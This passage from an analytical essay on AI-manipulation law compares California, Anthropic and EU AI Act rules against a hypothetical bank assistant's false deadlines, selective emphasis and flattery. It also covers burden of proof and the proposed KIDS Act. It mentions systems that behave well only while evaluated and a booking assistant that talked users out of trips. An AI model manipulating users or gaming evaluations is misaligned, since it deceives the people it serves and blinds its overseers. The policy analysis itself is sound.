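For the table, suppose that the bank built its assistant on Claude, that California's definition covered financial decisions as well as privacy choices, and that the false deadline and the omissions were deliberate.

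| Version | California's effect test | Anthropic's rules on method | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accurate facts | No | No | No |
| 2. False deadline | Yes, if it substantially impairs savers' decisions | Yes: false urgency | Only if significant harm is likely |
| 3. Good years only | Yes, if savers can't judge the risk without the losses | Yes: misleading selective emphasis | Only if significant harm is likely |
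| 4. Unintended flattery | Only if the compliments weaken savers' judgement enough | Yes, if the compliments are flattery | Only if they impair savers' decisions and significant harm is likely |

California's effect test and Anthropic's rules agree about most of these cases when the tactics work, but differ when a tactic fails. If savers routinely check the deadline and ignore it, California's test no longer covers version 2, but the assistant has still broken Anthropic's rule. This could matter a good deal in practice. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, a regulator applying a method rule would have found many more violations when the model was instructed to manipulate people, while one applying an effect rule might have found hardly any difference.

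The rules also differ in what someone has to judge in version 4. The effect test depends on measuring what the compliments do to savers, while Anthropic's rules require someone to decide when a compliment becomes flattery, which is difficult if the saver really has managed her money well.

If the model hallucinated the deadline, it wasn't trying to hurry anyone, so it is hard to say it broke a rule against manipulation. The bank might also have a defence under Article 5. California's approach would give the bank a reason to act once it knew the deadline was hurrying people, because it couldn't then excuse itself by saying nobody had intended this.

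### Choosing a basis to suit the purpose

Testers can count techniques such as false deadlines in a model's writing before its release, when it is too early to count the people it will harm. Akbulut and colleagues also hoped that techniques might predict outcomes, but their results gave this little support. The main reason to test for techniques may therefore be that they are objectionable in themselves.

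Lists of techniques are also easy to get around, even by accident. A ban on false confirmations alone would not have covered the next tactic of Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which was to talk users out of their trips. The European Commission also mentions systems that learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave well until the evaluation is over. Testers could then release a manipulative system without having seen it use any manipulative techniques.

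Compensation requires an effect, because someone must have lost something. A saver whose riskier fund doubled in value has no financial loss to recover, even if the deadline was dishonest. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, Lagodinsky and Vogelezang (2026) complain that the AI Act prohibits manipulative uses but assumes that compliance will prevent harm. They think that people harmed by a chatbot would face an impossible burden of proof now that the Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability.

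Some of that burden would remain under almost any law, because a claimant has to show what happened in her own case. Suppose 60 out of 100 savers who see the false deadline transfer money, compared with 40 out of 100 similar savers who don't see it. If the deadline never deterred anyone from transferring, it caused 20 of the 60 transfers. Each of the 60 can show only a one-in-three chance that the deadline caused her transfer. If a court required her to prove that this was more likely than not, all 60 would lose on these figures alone, including the 20 whom the deadline misled. To win, a saver would need evidence about her own thinking, such as a text message telling a friend that she had to decide before midnight.

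Blame depends more on the source. A bank that ordered the false deadlines deserves more blame than one whose model hallucinated a deadline despite careful testing, even if their customers lost the same amount. But intentions are hard to prove, and a company could avoid having any by letting automated tests choose its sales tactics. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by asking what the company should have known. Under Article 5, for example, it matters whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

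A designer who wants to prevent the harm has to know what is causing it. If savers keep regretting their transfers, the bank could remove the deadlines, show the losses or stop rewarding the assistant for sales. Ending the sales reward is more likely to work against tactics that nobody has noticed yet. But finding the cause takes time and experiments, and the bank may remove something harmless in the meantime. For example, Fang and colleagues' trial linked heavy use to dependence, but a designer couldn't tell from that link which feature to change, or whether any feature was responsible.

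On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that children can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. A four-week trial might miss a dependence that takes a year to develop, and a year-long trial with children would risk causing the harm it was meant to detect.

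If the authorities waited for proof of dependence, they would act too late to protect the first children affected. The word "likely" lets them act sooner, but they would have to predict the effect from the evidence available. Early on, much of that evidence would be about techniques, such as how the companion responds when a child says goodbye.
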